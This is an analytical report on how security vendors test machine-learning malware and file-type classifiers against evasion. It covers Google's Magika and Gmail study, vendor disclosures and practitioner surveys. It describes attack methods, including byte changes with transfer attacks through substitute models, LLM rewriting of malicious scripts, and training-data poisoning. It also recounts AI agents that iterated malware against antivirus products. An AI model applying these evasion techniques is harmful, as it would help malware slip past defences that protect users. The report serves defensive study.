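The team wanted to make Magika hard enough to fool that it would no longer be the weakest part of the system, though they did not expect to make it impossible to fool. They planned to leave the public model available and run a different, private one in Gmail, so that attackers would have to use transfer attacks. In the tests, the attacker knew the model's design, the training code and the type of defence, and could collect similar training data. The attacker lacked only the private model's weights and any secret settings.

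The simplest defence was to retrain the same model from a different random starting point, or seed. With 10 changed bytes, an attack developed on one such model succeeded against another 35% of the time, compared with 90% when the attacker had the target itself. But an attacker can train several substitutes and look for changes that fool all of them, and as the number of substitutes grew, the success rate approached that of a direct attack. Giving the private model a different architecture also helped against an attacker with one substitute, but less against one who trained several with varied designs.

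The team then tried hiding which parts of the file the private model reads. This greatly reduced the success rate of an attack built on one substitute model. An attacker who trained up to 4,096 substitutes, each reading slightly different parts, could still succeed more than 90% of the time. It took less effort to send the private model some test files, use its outputs to estimate which parts it read, and train substitutes to match.

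Another defence, called similarity unpairing, adjusts the public model so that its gradients point in different directions from the private model's. Changes that fool the public model are then less likely to fool the private one. The defence hardly affected accuracy, but attackers could again overcome it by training more substitute models, adjusted in the same way.

Adversarial training protected the model against roughly as many changed bytes as the training examples had included, and beyond that number the attack succeeded almost every time. Training on examples with up to 10 changed bytes lowered accuracy on unaltered files from 99% to 97%, and training on examples with up to 15 lowered it below 90%. For every billion files, a drop from 99% to 97% would mean 20 million more mistakes. The team did not pursue adversarial training further.

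The most effective defence scrambles the model's input with a secret key before the model classifies it. It uses the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which encrypts data over several rounds. The private model divides its 1,536 bytes of input into 96 blocks, applies one round of AES to each, and classifies the result. Without the key, an attacker can't predict how changing a byte will affect the scrambled input. Full encryption would make the file's type unrecognisable to Magika, but one round leaves enough of the pattern for a model to learn. More rounds reduced accuracy significantly. The single round added less than a microsecond per file.

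To test this defence, the team trained 512 substitutes with different keys and seeds and searched for changes that fooled them all. With 50 changed bytes, the attack fooled the private model only 20% of the time. This is a demanding test, because training that many substitutes could take a lot of computing. Fratantonio and colleagues needed nearly seven days to train the original Magika on one high-end graphics card. If each substitute took as long, training all 512 would take a hundred such cards about five weeks. A well-funded attacker could afford this and reuse the substitutes on any number of files, but most of the altered files would still go to the right scanner.

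The protection depends on secrecy, and the team acknowledges its limits. An attacker who obtained the private model and its key could still fool it. One who queried the private model directly, instead of relying on substitutes, could do better than the transfer attack. Enough random changes can also cause errors. The team confirmed that the malware still worked for the files in its Gmail demonstration, but didn't confirm this for all the formats.

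Google engineers have since added the AES defence to Gmail, and the team says that none of the published attacks still works there. Outsiders can't easily check this because Gmail no longer runs the public model. When it did, anyone could measure the robustness of the exact classifier in use, but now only Google can.

### Deployment before the published test

Magika was in use long before this test appeared. Google said in its February 2024 launch announcement, *Magika* (2024), that Magika was already routing files from Gmail, Google Drive and Safe Browsing, which warns people about dangerous websites. That September, Fratantonio and colleagues wrote that the model had run in production for more than six months with no significant concerns.

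The same paper warned that attackers might fool Magika with small changes to a file, and that making it resistant would take significant work. According to the 2025 study, the developers never presented Magika as robust and wrote that they were "looking forward to seeing adversarial examples from the community". Google's launch announcement, however, described attackers constantly trying to confuse file-type detection with "adversarially-crafted payloads", then introduced Magika as a way to address the problem. Someone who read only the announcement could easily have thought Google was claiming that Magika was robust.

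In July 2024, an outsider, lebr0nli, took up the invitation with *TGA file footer can be used to create adversarial examples* (2024), a post on the project's GitHub page. It included a working Linux program that Magika identified as an image with a score of 1.0. One of the developers replied that a newer version recognised the program correctly and suggested adding it to the project's test suite. He said they would also look into improving resistance to such attacks, though full protection was "likely an impossible task". Adding the file would stop that mistake from returning unnoticed, but it would not measure how easily someone could produce another. The systematic test appeared more than a year later.

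Google may have run tests that it didn't publish. But the 2025 study describes Magika as a standard neural network designed without adversarial examples in mind. Magika's developers had openly warned of this limitation, yet the study says that Gmail, a critical product, still relied on the model's robustness for some file types.

Using Magika may still have been the right decision. Gmail added it to existing detectors that attackers could already fool, often without any machine learning. Slides from hack.lu (2025), a security conference, describe a malicious Java program from 2020 attached to the end of a legitimate Windows installer. The traditional tool identified the file as an installer, and Magika sometimes did too. If Gmail had waited for a robust classifier, it would have missed the millions of Office files that Magika was sending to the right scanner each day. By testing Magika's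 robustness before deployment, the Gmail team could have kept that benefit and learned that running the public model unchanged was a bad idea. Even retraining the model with a new seed would have made the attack harder without reducing accuracy.

Google has since told Magika's other users little about robustness. Google's *Announcing Magika 1.0* (2025), which came out a month after the study, describes a faster program that recognises over 200 file types and has more than a million downloads a month, but mentions neither the attack nor the defence. Google's *Magika* page on GitHub gives accuracy and speed but no evasion rate. The 13-byte result applies to an earlier version, so it doesn't measure the current one's robustness. The research team released the code for its defence, but a secret key can't protect a model that everyone can download. Other companies would therefore have to train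 private versions on their own data.

A paper from CrowdStrike, a large seller of endpoint security products, leaves out the same measurement. *Fast And Accurate Text Content File Type Identification* (Nandan, Brautbar and Raff, 2026) reports that the company's model beats Magika on text files such as source code, with an average F1 of 98% against 91%, and runs almost four times as fast. The paper rejects one kind of older detector for security work because attackers can easily subvert it, but reports no attack on CrowdStrike's own model. CrowdStrike may have tested the model privately. Evidently, it is still acceptable to publish accuracy and speed without a robustness figure for this kind of security component.

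### How far the Gmail case generalises

The Gmail test was strong on some criteria for standard practice and weak on others. The team adapted its attacks to each defence, and the results led to a change in the product. But the published test came too late to hold back the classifier's release if it failed. It was also not an outside check, because Google employees ran it on a Google product, although they presented it at ACM CCS, a major academic security conference.

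Google was also unusually well placed to do this work. It employs specialists in adversarial machine learning and can afford to train hundreds of substitute models, and the Gmail team gave permission, helped with the defence and approved publication. A small email-security company may have none of these advantages, so we can't assume that it runs similar tests. Nor can we assume that other vendors do less because they publish less, since a vendor with a private model could run the same test without disclosing it.

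The study doesn't measure how well Gmail's malware scanners resist attack, because the attack was meant to misroute files away from the right scanner. It also doesn't report any criminal use of the method. It covers one version of one model and includes no schedule for repeating the attack when Google next retrains it.

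## What security vendors disclose about their own testing

Few vendors have published a test as complete as the Gmail one. Most vendors that discuss robustness do so in blog posts and conference slides, which are partly advertising and seldom reviewed by outsiders. These can show that a vendor has attacked at least one of its classifiers, and sometimes how. They are weaker evidence that the vendor tests every release this way, because each describes one moment and companies rarely announce that they have stopped testing.

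### CrowdStrike's adversarial pipeline

One of the fuller accounts is CrowdStrike's *Leveraging the Dark Side* (2023). The company says it improves detection by "red teaming our own ML malware classifiers". It automates much of this work with a system called the Adversarial Pipeline, which has generators for each file format it supports. The generators alter known malware, for example by adding a megabyte of random English words or sections of clean code. They run in parallel and can produce millions of different files, which CrowdStrike adds to its classifiers' training data.

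The altered files are working programs, unlike the feature lists in Kaspersky's 2021 test. CrowdStrike can run them against its Falcon sensor, the software it installs on customers' computers. Its researchers can also add new attacks quickly, including ones that outsiders have published.

CrowdStrike says that training on the altered files produced a 19% increase in "retention of malware samples at high confidence levels", which presumably means that more malware kept a high malicious score after the generators had altered it. CrowdStrike doesn't give the starting figure or say whether the increase is relative or in percentage points. If 60 of every 100 altered files had kept a high score before that training, a relative increase of 19% would raise that to about 71, while an increase of 19 percentage points would raise it to 79.

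The other result comes from an experiment on a subset of files chosen to resemble real-world samples. As the team added more altered files to the training data, the detection rate rose from 80% to 90%, a large gain that halved the number of missed files. The false positive rate stayed fixed, at a level CrowdStrike does not state. It is unclear whether the subset contained any altered files. If it didn't, the experiment shows that altered files are useful training data, which is good for customers, but it doesn't measure robustness.

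CrowdStrike doesn't report how often attacks succeeded before and after the extra training. It also doesn't report testing on types of attack left out of the training data. Such testing matters because Li and colleagues found that protection against one attack may not carry over to another.

CrowdStrike also does not say that its generators search for a classifier's weak points by watching its score. They may only apply a set list of changes, which would make the test much less demanding than an adaptive attack. A vendor would need an automated pipeline like this one to test every release, but CrowdStrike describes no schedule, pass mark or outside check of the pipeline's results. It cites independent evaluations, including an award from the testing company SE Labs for stopping ransomware. That award was for the whole Falcon platform, which has behavioural detection as well as the classifiers.

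### Attacks with a reported success rate

Trend Micro and Palo Alto Networks have published more about how often their attacks worked. Trend Micro's *Making Machine Learning Systems Robust for Security*, from 2018, describes a search that starts with a malicious Windows program and a list of 32 possible changes. The software applies random combinations of these changes, keeps the files that score as least malicious and alters them again. A sandbox then checks which files still run.

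About one in 60 of the generated files both ran and escaped detection. When the team repeated the attack without access to the score, the rate fell to one in 500. Most of these failures were broken files, as only about 3% of the generated files still ran after the changes. About 7% went undetected, and multiplying the two rates gives roughly one in 500. When the team started again from a file that had already succeeded, about half of the new files went undetected and the success rate rose to 1.5%.

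These figures count generated files, so they can't be compared with an attack success rate, which counts the pieces of malware that an attacker manages to disguise. One success in 500 is enough for an attacker, who needs only one file to get through and can easily generate 500 by computer. Trend Micro concluded that products should hide their scores. In its own test, hiding the score made the attack take about eight times as much work but didn't stop it.

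Eight years ago, Trend Micro recommended continuously generating adversarial examples and retraining classifiers on them, which is close to the standard of testing every release. The company did not say whether it followed this advice, which product's classifier it attacked, or how a retrained version performed.

Palo Alto Networks attacked its own classifier for malicious JavaScript, the code that runs inside webpages. *Now You See Me, Now You Don't*, published in late 2024 by the company's Unit 42 research team, describes how the team used a large language model to rewrite malicious scripts in several steps. The team's program used the classifier's score to choose among the rewritten versions and discarded any that behaved differently from the original. On a few hundred scripts, the attack changed the classifier's verdict from malicious to benign 88% of the time.

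The team also uploaded one rewritten script to VirusTotal. Thirteen products had detected the original, but none detected the new version, even after four days. This shows that the attack can transfer to other companies' products, though one script is little evidence of how often it does.

The team then rewrote real phishing scripts collected in 2021 or earlier to create 10,000 new ones, and added these to the training data. The retrained classifier detected 10% more of the real malicious scripts from 2022 onwards. The company put a classifier trained this way into Advanced URL Filtering, its service for blocking dangerous webpages. Testing on later scripts shows that the benefit extends to malware the team had not seen when it made the training data.

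But the 88% measures resistance to a deliberate attack, while the 10% measures detection of ordinary malware. Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 does not report repeating the attack on the retrained classifier, so the 88% might have fallen sharply or hardly changed. Jurečková and colleagues saw both outcomes after adversarial training on different malware families. Unit 42 also doesn't give a false positive rate, so the extra detections could have come with more false alarms.

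### Substitutes for a real attack

Other vendors have tested easier attacks than getting a working file past a product's classifier, such as attacks on public models. Elastic's *Machine Learning Static Evasion Competition* describes a 2019 contest co-sponsored by Endgame, a security company that Elastic later acquired. Contestants had full access to three open-source classifiers and tried to disguise 50 malicious programs without breaking them. According to CrowdStrike's *Hardening Neural Networks for Computer Security Against Adversarial Attack* (2019), the winner achieved 100% evasion by adding text to the files.

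To defend against this kind of attack, CrowdStrike trained a neural network on pairs of files, an original and a copy with random text added at the end, and penalised the network for treating the two differently. This made the network consistently harder to evade with added text. But CrowdStrike used the public EMBER data and features, and it warned readers that the results had no bearing on the models in its products.

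A second approach is to simulate the result of an attack. In a 2018 talk at Black Hat, a security conference, Parikh, Stewart and Treit explained how Microsoft was hardening Defender's cloud service. The service ran many classifiers with different features, training data and algorithms, and another model, the ensemble, combined their outputs. The team assumed that an attacker had compromised one classifier and found that the ensemble still worked well at a false positive rate of 1%. They also added up to ten classifiers that gave random answers. With all ten, the detection rate fell from 96.18% to 95.85% and the false positive rate rose from 0.87% to 0.91%.

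The ensemble evidently tolerates a broken component. Random answers are also relatively easy to handle, since the ensemble can learn to ignore them. An altered file is harder, because it may fool several classifiers at once, especially if they examine the same features. The false positive rates in these tests are high for a security product. The talk's example is a single Defender model with a false positive rate of 0.0001%, 10,000 times lower than 1%.

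Parikh and colleagues also describe a real attempt to manipulate Defender's training data. Attackers sent Microsoft synthetic traffic designed to build up a good reputation for a digital certificate, which identifies who made a piece of software. They had guessed some of the main features that Microsoft's models used. Microsoft first noticed an unusually large share of unclassified traffic. The team then built additional models with other features and used them to filter the fake traffic out of the training data. Microsoft was therefore adapting its defences to real attackers by 2018, although it learned of this weakness from an attack rather than a planned test.

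ReversingLabs, which sells file-analysis products, altered lists of features directly, because building working Windows programs with the same changes is difficult. The company made up to ten random changes to each of millions of samples and counted how many verdicts changed. When it trained a new model with random changes of the same kind, the number of changed verdicts fell almost to zero, with no drop in performance on unaltered files. ReversingLabs presents the exact rates only in charts.

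Random changes are a weak test. In Eykholt and colleagues' experiments, a thorough search fooled the same classifier far more often than a random search did. ReversingLabs also used similar changes for training and testing, so its result may not apply to other attacks. Still, it makes the clearest commitment to regular work of any of these vendors, saying that all its machine-learning models for Windows malware will receive this adversarial training "from now on". The training is useful, but ReversingLabs does not promise a test that each model must pass.

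BlackBerry Cylance described its defences without reporting a test. Malware classifiers can rely on file size or on text that happens to be common in harmless programs, and attackers can change both. *Adversarial ML*, a 2019 slide deck by Slawinski and Fu, lists four defences for the company's CylancePROTECT product, including less reliance on such features and training on adversarial examples. The slides give no evasion rate, so customers could not tell how well the defences worked. Researchers at Skylight bypassed Cylance's model.

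### What vendors check before a release

Vendors publish more about how they check new models for ordinary errors than about how they test them against attackers. CrowdStrike (2022) says it scans huge numbers of files, including some that may not be in its collection, before releasing a model, to reduce false positives and improve detection. In March 2025, CrowdStrike described a way to prevent "surprise" false positives, where a new model flags a clean file that the previous model had passed. In one experiment, the method reduced these from 32 to 26 while losing only seven of 28,111 malware detections. CrowdStrike says a vendor must ensure that each release improves on the last, and in this work it judges improvement mainly by false positives.

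CrowdStrike (2025) followed this in August by describing how it divides data between training and testing. If closely related events end up in both sets, a model can appear to recognise new threats when it has already seen near-copies of them. Microsoft had dealt with a similar problem in 2018. After Parikh and colleagues removed features that gave away the correct label, their measured detection rate fell from 92% to 82%. This careful work shows that these companies will accept a less flattering number to get a more accurate one, but none of it involves an attacker who responds to the model.

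Some vendor language can obscure this difference. Google (2023) said it had "battle-tested" RETVec, a component that converts text into numbers for Gmail's spam classifier, for a year. Using it raised the spam detection rate by 38% and lowered the false positive rate by 19.4%. These figures are relevant to security because spammers try to disguise their messages, but neither is an attack success rate.

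CrowdStrike has recent experience testing AI systems against attackers. It sells CrowdStrike AI Red Team Services, which tests customers' AI systems, including large language models. In June 2025, its researchers presented a tool that automatically looks for weaknesses in such models, according to CrowdStrike's *AI & Machine Learning* blog page. As of June 2026, the four newest engineering posts on the CrowdStrike blog were all from 2025. They covered EMBER2024, an attack on Mac computers, the division of data and unexpected false positives. None gave an update on the Adversarial Pipeline, though the company may still use it.

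In January 2026, an independent body certified CrowdStrike's management of AI under an international standard, ISO 42001. According to the company's announcement (CrowdStrike, 2026), the audit covered governance, policies, risk management and development practices, and the certificate includes its endpoint product. The announcement doesn't report how often anyone evaded a classifier, or say that the auditors tried to.

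A vendor that tests a model once may face attackers who test their malware repeatedly. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) describes an intruder the company found in a customer's network in May 2026. About a dozen AI agents were writing malware and testing it against Sophos, CrowdStrike and Windows Defender, each on a separate virtual machine. The agents saved every result and used it to improve the next version, eventually producing more than 70 evasion techniques. The intruder later used the output in a ransomware attack. It isn't clear how many of the techniques targeted classifiers rather than other parts of the products.

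### Evasive malware in EMBER2024

Vendors can also test classifiers on malware that has already evaded other products. The EMBER2024 dataset, whose developers include employees of CrowdStrike and Cisco, includes a challenge set for this purpose. To build it, Joyce and colleagues took files that every product on VirusTotal had missed, scanned them again at least 30 days later, and kept those that at least five unrelated products then detected as malicious.

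They measured performance with the area under the precision–recall curve (PR AUC), which summarises precision and recall over all thresholds. A perfect classifier scores 1. The general classifier scored 0.9971 on the ordinary test files and 0.5722 when the challenge files replaced the ordinary malware.

This comparison somewhat exaggerates the drop. Half of the ordinary test files were malicious, but only about 2% were after the replacement. That alone lowers precision, because false alarms make up a larger share of all alarms. The ROC AUC, which does not depend on the proportion of malware, fell from 0.9969 to 0.9542. This means the chance that the classifier would score a random clean file above a random malicious one rose from about 0.3% to 4.6%.

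Another experiment suggests that most of the drop is real. Joyce and colleagues combined the same clean files with 2,709 malicious files from families absent from the training data. Malware was even rarer in this mixture, at about 0.9%, yet the PR AUC was 0.8992. The challenge files were therefore harder to detect than unfamiliar malware. Difficulty also varied by file type. Classifiers trained on a single type scored 0.8539 for programs built with Microsoft's .NET, 0.4651 for other 64-bit Windows programs and 0.2374 for Android apps.

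The challenge set gives vendors an easy additional check using files from real attackers, but it cannot include the most successful evasions. Joyce and colleagues labelled a file benign if no product detected it on the later scan, so malware that was still undetected then could have ended up among the benign files. A robustness test can find weaknesses that no one has exploited yet, or that no one has noticed.

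In its September 2025 post about the dataset by Joyce and colleagues, CrowdStrike says the challenge set shows where existing products struggle, but doesn't report how its own Falcon classifiers perform on it. Outsiders can reproduce the public model's result, but that doesn't let them estimate how a commercial product would perform.

### The disclosures compared

The table lists the main vendor accounts of testing or hardening. The Google entry refers to the defended Gmail model in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, and the Kaspersky entries refer to its two 2021 tests. "Outside check" means someone independent of the vendor tested the classifier or verified the result.

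| Vendor | Date | Product or model | Kind of attack | Number reported | Repeated per release | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Parikh and colleagues | 2018 | Defender cloud ensemble | Simulated failure of classifiers, changed features | Detection 96.18% to 95.85% with ten random classifiers | Not stated | Not stated |
| Trend Micro | 2018 | Not stated | Altered working Windows files | One success per 60 files with scores, one per 500 without | Recommended, but not stated whether done | Not stated |
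| BlackBerry Cylance, Slawinski and Fu | 2019 | CylancePROTECT | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Kaspersky | 2021 | Network similar to its product model | Altered features | 89% of detections removed | Not stated | Not stated |
| Kaspersky | 2021 | DeepQuarantine email filter | Poisoning | 0.1% of training data was enough | Not stated | Not stated |
| CrowdStrike | 2023 | Falcon malware classifiers | Altered working files | Detection 80% to 90% on a chosen subset after training | Not stated | Not stated |
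| Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 | 2024 | JavaScript classifier | Rewritten working scripts | 88% of verdicts changed, before retraining | Not stated | Not stated |
| Google | 2025 | Gmail file-type classifier | Changed bytes, transfer attack | 20% success with 50 changed bytes | Not stated | No |
| ReversingLabs | Not stated | Windows malware models | Random changes to features | Changed verdicts "almost reduced to zero" | Adversarial training yes, testing not stated | Not stated |

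The figures can't be used to rank the vendors because they measure different things. Palo Alto's 88% refers to scripts that the attack managed to disguise, while Trend Micro's one in 60 refers to attempts. CrowdStrike's 90% is a detection rate, so a higher figure is better, whereas a higher figure for Google would be worse. None of the entries concerns a network monitor.

The vendors' accounts best meet the criteria for standard practice that concern the attacks themselves. Google adapted its attack to each defence, and Kaspersky, Trend Micro and Palo Alto Networks used searches that responded to the classifier. The accounts give much less evidence of what happens afterwards. None of these vendors describes a pass mark for robustness or says that a bad result delayed a release. Several did change a model after an attack, so the results can influence a product even without a formal release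 requirement.

### Which vendors publish

Published accounts can't establish the remaining criterion, that most vendors do this testing. Suppose 20 of 100 vendors test their classifiers. Ten get good results and five of those publish, while one of the ten with bad results publishes too. Now suppose 80 of the 100 test, but their managers are more cautious about publishing, so again only five good results and one bad one appear. Readers couldn't tell the two cases apart from the published results.

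In the accounts in the table, Palo Alto Networks admitted that its attack usually worked, and Kaspersky admitted that its attack removed most detections. But Palo Alto's account ends with an improved model in a product, and Google's study ends with a defence in Gmail. A vendor that has fixed a weakness can benefit from publicising it, but one that can't fix it has strong reasons to stay quiet, both to protect its sales and to avoid helping attackers. The published record therefore probably makes hardening look easier than it is.

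Vendors can have legitimate reasons for secrecy. CrowdStrike lists customer privacy and the need to hide defenders' capabilities from attackers among the barriers to releasing security data. The table has no entries for endpoint vendors ESET and SentinelOne, email security vendor Proofpoint, or network monitoring vendor Darktrace, but they may still test their classifiers.

Secrecy explains some omissions better than others. Publishing a successful attack could help criminals, and they might use an evasion rate to choose which product to target. It is harder to see how they would benefit from learning that a vendor attacks every new model and holds back those that do badly. A vendor could disclose that policy at almost no risk, so silence about testing schedules and release requirements is somewhat better evidence that the vendor has none than silence about attacks would be that it hasn't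 tried any. It is still weak evidence, because customers may never have asked.

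## What surveys and interviews show

An anonymous survey might reach vendors that publish nothing about their testing. Since 2020, researchers have published several studies of people who build machine-learning systems, but most of the participants worked outside the security industry, and the researchers mostly asked about topics other than testing.

Knowing that attackers can fool a model, defending the model, and attacking it to measure how often it fails are three different things, though they are easy to confuse. A company may know about evasion and do nothing about it. It may train a classifier on adversarial examples without measuring how much that helped. Or it may test a model carefully, find a serious weakness and have no defence.

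### Who took part

The earliest of these studies, *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020), is based on interviews with 28 organisations, mostly in the United States and Europe. At each one, the researchers questioned the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for security. At some, one person did both jobs. Ten were in cybersecurity, more than in any other field. The researchers all worked at Microsoft, which sells security products and machine-learning services and so has a commercial interest in the subject. They don't explain how they chose the organisations.

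For *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* (2022), Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues interviewed 15 people at European start-ups with fewer than 200 employees. Three worked in cybersecurity, two of them for the same company. The team also approached two large multinationals, but both declined to take part after internal risk assessments. Large security vendors might well decline for the same reason.

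The other studies used questionnaires. Boenisch, Battis and colleagues (2021), in *I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems*, advertised theirs on Reddit, LinkedIn and other sites between July and October 2020. Of the 1,471 people who clicked on the link, 94 finished, and 83 remained after the researchers removed students. Participants were unpaid and knew the subject was security and privacy, so people who already cared about it were probably more likely to finish. The results don't show how many participants worked for security vendors.

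Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) surveyed 139 practitioners for *Machine Learning Security in Industry*. Fifteen worked in IT security, and up to 35 may have been academics with no industry experience. The team found many of the participants in online communities, including one for the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a library of attacks and defences. The members of that community presumably know more about attacks than most developers do. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) recruited 271 practitioners between April and July 2023 for a second survey, *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*. About 37 of them worked for cybersecurity companies.

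Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 professionals for *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*. Nine had worked in security, though not necessarily for a vendor. The researchers recruited some of the 12 at a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity, so the answers may be much older than the paper.

The label "cybersecurity" only roughly identifies companies that sell products with classifiers in them. It would cover a consultancy that has never trained a malware detector, and it could leave out Google, even though Gmail's filters use classifiers.

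### Knowledge and defences

Three of the studies give figures for both knowledge and defences:

| Study | Knowledge of attacks | Defences |
|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues, 2020 | 5 of 28 organisations had working knowledge | 3 of 25 said they secured their systems |
| Boenisch and colleagues, 2021 | 76% had heard of at least one of four attacks | 10–20% had a defence against any given attack |
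| Grosse and colleagues, 2022 | 29% reported knowledge of attacks on machine learning | An average of about 3 of 7 listed measures |

These figures can't show a trend because each team defined knowledge and defences differently. Having heard of an attack takes much less understanding than having a working knowledge of it. The seven measures in the 2022 survey included documentation and guidelines, which count as much in the average as a change to the model.

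Most of the people Kumar and colleagues interviewed in 2020 regarded attacks on machine learning as a distant threat. One security analyst called them "futuristic" and worried instead about phishing and ordinary malware. Only six organisations were ready to assign staff to the problem. Ten organisations named poisoning as the attack that would hurt most, and only two named adversarial examples. Evasion is the obvious threat to a malware classifier, yet most of the ten cybersecurity organisations in the study must have named something else. They could choose only one attack, and they may have been thinking of models other than their detectors.

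Bieringer's team found that their interviewees often mixed attacks on models with ordinary security, and might start an answer by talking about evasion and end it by talking about cryptographic keys. This problem affects every survey on the subject, because a respondent who mixes the two could truthfully say that the company tests the security of its models and mean that a penetration tester checked the server they run on.

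People in security seem more concerned about attacks on machine learning than others. In the 2022 survey by Grosse and colleagues, the 15 participants who worked in IT security gave higher relevance ratings to evasion, backdoors (a form of poisoning that makes a model give a chosen answer whenever it sees a certain pattern) and membership inference (working out whether a particular record was in the training data). However, the researchers compared ratings for six threats, and only the difference for backdoors would remain significant after a standard correction for multiple comparisons. Kakkad and colleagues also found more concern among participants with a security background, but no significant difference for those with a machine-learning background. They had only 12 participants. Knowledge of these attacks is therefore probably more common at security vendors than in these samples as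 a whole.

People who consider security important don't necessarily defend their models. Among Boenisch's participants, 65% called securing their models important or very important, but they knew no more about attacks and defences than the rest. Up to half had used general measures such as access control and cleaning their training data, but few had used adversarial training.

In the 2022 survey, 24 of the 139 respondents said that someone had circumvented their AI systems, but only five described an attack on a model. Three of these were evasion cases. In one, job applicants gamed a recruitment system. The other two were image-recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, which the respondents doubted were deliberate. In one of the two poisoning cases, workers who felt threatened by automation sabotaged the labels they were supposed to add.

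None of the five described malware getting past a detector. One respondent mentioned a malware family so common in the training data that it made the next model worse, but blamed a badly configured filter. The lack of malware cases is weak evidence of how often attackers evade security products, because the sample included only 15 people in IT security and a company may never notice a successful evasion.

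### Testing

The published results give no figure for the share of companies that run robustness tests, though two of the questionnaires came close to asking.

In 2022, Grosse and colleagues included "security testing" in a list of measures that participants could tick. They published how many measures participants ticked but not which ones, so readers can't tell how many chose security testing. Some who did probably meant ordinary penetration tests rather than attacks on models. However, one respondent reported seeing poisoning and evasion during a penetration test, so at least one company's testers had attacked a model.

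In Boenisch and colleagues' survey, 10–20% of respondents reported having "implemented solutions to prevent this type of attack". The paper's text instead describes them as having "implemented an attack", for example to check whether a defence would hold, so anyone who quotes it without checking the questionnaire will misreport the figure as a rate of testing.

The same questionnaire provides better evidence through a question about eight software libraries that contain ready-made attacks, including CleverHans, AdverTorch, Foolbox and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. The researchers call the share of people who had used any given library "remarkably low". Someone who has never used an attack library has probably not run many robustness tests, at least in an ordinary company. This is weaker evidence about security vendors, because they need attacks that keep a malicious file working, and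 CrowdStrike and Trend Micro wrote their own.

Kumar and colleagues say that no company except Facebook has explored red teaming of machine-learning systems, and they recommend adding attacks to the automated checks that developers run on new code. The claim about red teaming is their own judgement, not a count of respondents' answers. It is too broad for security vendors, since Trend Micro had published its attack on a malware classifier two years earlier.

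Survey figures for all industries may not apply to security, because outsiders' access to models varies. In a 2023 survey by Grosse and colleagues, 48.1% of participants said that outsiders couldn't send their model any inputs, and only 34.6% gave outsiders the access that a black-box evasion attack needs. A hospital whose model never leaves its own network might reasonably decide not to test for evasion, but an antivirus vendor doesn't have that reason, because anyone who buys its product can scan as many files as they like.

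More recent studies have examined testing directly, but for generative AI. *Organization Matters* (2025) draws on interviews with 17 people in China involved in red teaming, and *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) draws on interviews with 22 AI practitioners about red teaming language models. The researchers in China excluded two people who tested AI systems in textile manufacturing because that work didn't concern AI-generated content, so they would probably have excluded someone who tests malware classifiers too. Both teams looked for people who already did this work or were close to it, so their interviews can describe how testers work but not how many companies have testers.

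### Reading the figure of 25 in 28

Kumar and colleagues write in their introduction that 25 of 28 organisations (89%) lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. Their detailed results give 22 of 25, because they leave out three government organisations that did not answer the question satisfactorily. The introduction seems to count those three as lacking tools.

If the 28 had been a random sample, a 95% confidence interval would show how far chance alone might have moved the result. One common formula for small samples, the Wilson interval, is

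(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

where p is the share in the sample, n is the number of organisations and z is 1.96. With p = 25/28 and n = 28, this gives (0.961 ± 0.134) ÷ 1.137, or about 73% to 96%. Using 22 of 25 instead gives 70% to 96%, so the discrepancy hardly matters. In either case, a random sample of this size would be enough to conclude that most organisations lacked the tools.

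But the sample wasn't random, and the interval doesn't account for how the organisations were recruited. Suppose that organisations without the right tools were twice as likely to agree to an interview, perhaps because they hoped Microsoft would give them advice. If the true share without tools were 80%, the sample would contain eight organisations without tools for every one with them, or 89%. Interviewing 2,800 organisations recruited in the same way would narrow the interval to about one percentage point on either side of 89%, and the true figure of 80% would be well outside it.

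### From these samples to security vendors

Kumar and colleagues don't report the cybersecurity organisations' answers separately, but the totals put a limit on them. Only three organisations in the whole study said that they secured their systems, and the three without a usable answer were all government bodies. At least seven of the ten cybersecurity organisations must therefore have said no. (Even the ten is slightly uncertain, because the paper's list of organisation types adds up to 29.)

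If exactly seven said no, the 95% interval for a random sample would run from 40% to 89%. If all ten did, it would run from 72% to 100%. So a lack of adequate defences may well have been common among security companies in 2020. The figures don't support a stronger conclusion, and they are six years old and don't concern testing.

The unpublished answers on "security testing" from 2022 also wouldn't establish whether vendors routinely test their classifiers against attackers. If 8 of the 15 people in IT security had ticked the box, the 95% confidence interval would be 30% to 75%, and some of the 15 may have worked for the same company.

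These studies therefore can't be used to estimate, even roughly, what share of security vendors test their classifiers. Several vendors have published tests, so the share is above zero, but the surveys are compatible with almost anything from a small minority to nearly all. It would be a mistake to quote the 89% as evidence that vendors don't test, or to assume that they must test because their staff know more about attacks than other developers do.

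### A survey that would answer the question

A useful survey would start with a list of vendors that train their own classifiers for endpoint, email, phishing or network products. The roughly 70 antivirus products on VirusTotal would make up much of the endpoint section. There are few enough companies that researchers could contact all of them instead of drawing a sample.

The response rate would then matter more than the size of the survey. Suppose the list has 100 vendors, 60 reply and 30 say they test. The true share could be as low as 30%, if none of the vendors that didn't reply test, or as high as 70%, if they all do. With 90 replies and 45 vendors that test, the range would be only 45% to 55%. To get that many replies, the researchers would probably have to promise not to name companies or publish successful attacks.

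The person who approves new versions of the classifier should answer for each vendor, so that three colleagues don't count as three companies. The questions should describe the activity instead of using terms such as "red teaming" or "security testing":

- In the past 12 months, has anyone altered malicious inputs that this classifier detects, to see whether it would then miss them?
- How many new versions of the classifier did you release in that time, and how many did you test this way first?
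- Did the testers adapt their attack to the classifier's defences?
- What result would stop a release, and has that ever happened?
- Has anyone outside the company repeated the test or inspected the results?

The researchers could ask similar questions about altered training data. They should ask about knowledge and defences separately. They should also report the answers weighted by each vendor's number of customers.

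Vendors would have a reason to exaggerate even in an anonymous survey. To check their answers, the researchers could randomly pick some of the vendors that claim to test and ask in confidence to see the dated report of their latest test. If 5 of 20 could not produce one, a survey in which 60% of vendors claimed to test would support a figure closer to 45%.

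## What outside researchers have found, and what limits them

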